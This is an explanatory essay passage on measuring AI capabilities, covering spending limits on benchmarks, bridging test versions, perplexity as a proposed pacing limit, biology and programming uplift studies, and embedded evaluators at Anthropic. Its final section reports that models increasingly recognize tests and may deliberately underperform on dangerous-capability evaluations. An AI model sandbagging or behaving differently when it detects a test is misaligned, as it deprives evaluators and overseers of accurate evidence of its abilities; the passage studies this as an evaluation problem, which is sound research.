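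Testers can make an old test harder without writing new questions by limiting how much a model may spend on computing for each task. METR (2026) points out that a low limit can distinguish between models that would all do well with a larger budget. The figures in this table are invented.

| Spending per task | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 45% |
| $10 | 60% | 80% |
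| $1,000 | 96% | 97% |

The $1 limit shows most clearly that B is the stronger model. But an attacker might well spend $1,000, and with that much money both models can do nearly everything on the test. So a spending limit that works well for ranking models is a poor way to judge danger unless the testers set it at what a serious attacker would pay.

### A standing bridge between versions

Replacing a test can make new results hard to compare with past ones. In its 2026 revision of the time-horizon tasks, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Its estimate of the pace of progress then rose, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the revision. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, and the analysis puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year. Models may have started to improve faster, but changing the tasks can make a trend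 steeper even if they haven't.

Evaluators can separate these explanations by running preserved models on both sets of tasks. Three old models might have time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes on the old tasks, and 10, 25 and 62 minutes on the new ones. The horizon would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 from one model to the next on the new tasks, instead of 2. Because the models haven't changed, the steeper trend must come from the tasks.

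Keeping scores comparable across several versions of a benchmark requires work long before anyone needs the comparison. Testers have to keep a fairly large set of anchor tasks private. If a model can solve half of such tasks, its score has a standard error of 11 percentage points on 20 tasks and 5 points on 100. Testers also have to introduce each new version before models saturate the old one, and keep one set-up unchanged. Developers have to keep the models used to link versions available, including the helpful-only variants.

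Anchor tasks can become easier for later models, because developers may train those models on similar tasks. Preserved models can also help detect this. If the old models solve 40 per cent of both the anchor tasks and a new set, the two sets are about equally hard for them. If the latest model solves 90 per cent of the anchor tasks but only 70 per cent of the new ones, the anchor tasks have probably leaked or become familiar.

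Linking an old test to its replacement is the testers' method that transfers best to AI, because preserved models make it easier than it ever was with people. A developer could use it to convert a cut score on the old test to the equivalent score on the new one, so that a threshold kept its meaning. But if the old cut score was in the wrong place, the new one would be too.

### Problems that nobody has solved

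Models won't quickly reach the top score on a test made of unsolved problems. FrontierMath, for example, now includes some open problems in mathematics. Once a solution is published, later models may learn it from their training data, so testers have to compare models by giving them the same batch of problems at the same time. To compare a model from June with one from December, they would have to keep the June model and give both models the December problems.

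Unsolved problems are badly suited to ruling out a dangerous capability, because that requires tasks that anyone capable of the harm could do. Plenty of biologists who could make something dangerous have never solved a famous open problem in the field. A model that fails on such problems may still be able to do what those biologists can, though success would be strong evidence of unusual ability. In cybersecurity, where the equivalent is finding unknown flaws in real software, every success also creates something an attacker could use.

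### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't use questions at all. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. They can then show it text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each piece that actually came next:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

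perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive pieces, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Like a count of correct answers on an unchanged test, perplexity doesn't have to be reset to an average. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As a first step, OpenAI published its own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of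 Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures too and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training when a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives some scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, and Lorica adds the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

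| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. If the two scales are similar, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is also larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public version of the index.

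Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one might look like an ordinary technical choice. The way a model divides up text also changes its perplexity. If a model gives a sentence an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, its perplexity is 10 when it splits the sentence into four pieces and about 3.2 when it splits it into eight. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies. The comparison would also need a common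 unit, such as loss per character.

The third objection is that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman researchers. They still favour the proposal because an imperfect standard could be improved, but they would prefer it to also limit the build-up of methods that companies have discovered but not yet used.

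Another weakness of perplexity as a measure of danger is its detachment from practical evaluations, which Pachocki listed as a challenge. Nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to being able to plan an attack. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. Perplexity is a good candidate for tracking the trend in pretraining from one model to the next and for warning developers that a new model needs closer testing, but the threshold for danger would have to come from other evidence. Kaplan suggests also tracking the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

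### Novices with and without AI

Tests of a model by itself leave out the person who would use it. Two uplift studies from 2026 included that person by giving biology novices leading models from around mid-2025, but the studies reached very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each usually did one coding task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds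 ratio.

The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but models working alone often did better than the novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, the novices with AI scored 25 per cent and a model alone scored 49 per cent. People more skilled at using the models might have gained more, so a small gain among novices is weak evidence that nobody else would get much help.

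In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment into a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Without being taught how, the participants did five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | On a computer | In the laboratory |
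|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on the problems | Finishing the three core tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

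This trial is better evidence about the physical stage of the danger than any written test, and it supports the sceptics who say that benchmarks leave out the hard part. But it rules out only large effects. So few people finished that the results are consistent with AI raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to as much as 17 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The results also came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, when developers had already replaced the models used.

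### Programmers who won't work without AI

An uplift study needs people who will do the task without AI, and METR has found them increasingly hard to recruit. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their own projects when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). They submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each.

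This time, tasks took the original programmers an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new programmers 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable. More programmers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One programmer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

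For example, a programmer might have 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 80 per cent on the other 30, so the true saving is 31 per cent. If the programmer keeps those 30 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 10 per cent.

The comparison may also err in the other direction. People who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it would be to someone who never had it. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that might deter even more of the keenest users.

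In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' computers and network, and only four of the 76 people in the group without AI reported using any. Researchers can therefore still have a comparison group when they control the setting. If another team repeats the trial with newer models, it can use the 6.6 per cent who finished without AI as a fixed standard, provided the tasks, the laboratory and the kind of people stay much the same.

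### Evaluators inside the company

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and questions, and cited its own research on how poorly people estimate such effects.

The later METR assessment used company records instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

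Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The central figure still comes from benchmarks, so inside access doesn't remove the problems of saturated and over-practised tests.

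Evaluators can still look for causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone has multiplied it by about 1.7. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on the policy's wording as well as the precision of the measurement. It would fall short if AI alone had to double the pace. But on Cotra's reading, an overall doubling is enough if AI is a plausible cause, and Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

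Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

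The public still has to trust METR, which took no payment for the work but could not publish most of its best evidence. Having more than one evaluator would help, since two groups that had seen the same records could dispute each other's conclusions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This approach suits automated research because the research happens inside the company, which keeps records of it. Evaluators would learn much less this way about biological weapons or cyberattacks, because the people who might use AI for them work outside the company.

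### Where models differ from people

The speed of AI progress limits which remedies AI testers can borrow. The publisher of the WAIS-5 took eleven months to test its reference sample. At the traditional rate, Americans' scores would have risen about 0.3 IQ points in that time, too little to notice. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about eightfold in eleven months. An AI test therefore needs a planned replacement from the day it comes out, and a developer's rules have to cover what happens if the replacement is late.

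Norms also describe a whole population, and most people in a reference sample are near the average, whereas the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable model that someone can misuse. An error at the top of the scale is far more serious for AI because a company can run thousands of copies of its best model at once, while an exceptional person can do only one person's work. Psychologists could hardly find 30 people with an IQ above 160, but AI evaluators can run the strongest model as many times as their budget allows, so they are short of sufficiently hard tasks rather than test-takers.

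Developers can also train directly for whatever a test measures. Teachers did something similar in the 1980s, but they had only a school year, and children forgot some of what they were taught. A developer can turn one type of question into thousands of practice tasks and train its next model on all of them. If the test measures a dangerous skill, this training may make the model more dangerous as well as raise its score.

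Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. In November 2026, METR published a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor of 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test's surroundings looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model can recognize a test without cheating on it, and people nearly always know when they are taking an IQ test. But most people want a high score. Psychologists have had to check for deliberate failure because a few want a low one, such as a prisoner whose life depends on it.

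A model that recognized a dangerous-capability test could have a similar reason to do badly, so evaluators need separate evidence that it tried. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could train a model further to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. The same training could expose abilities that the model itself has hidden. If a little of this training raises the score sharply, the model could probably do much of the work before the training.
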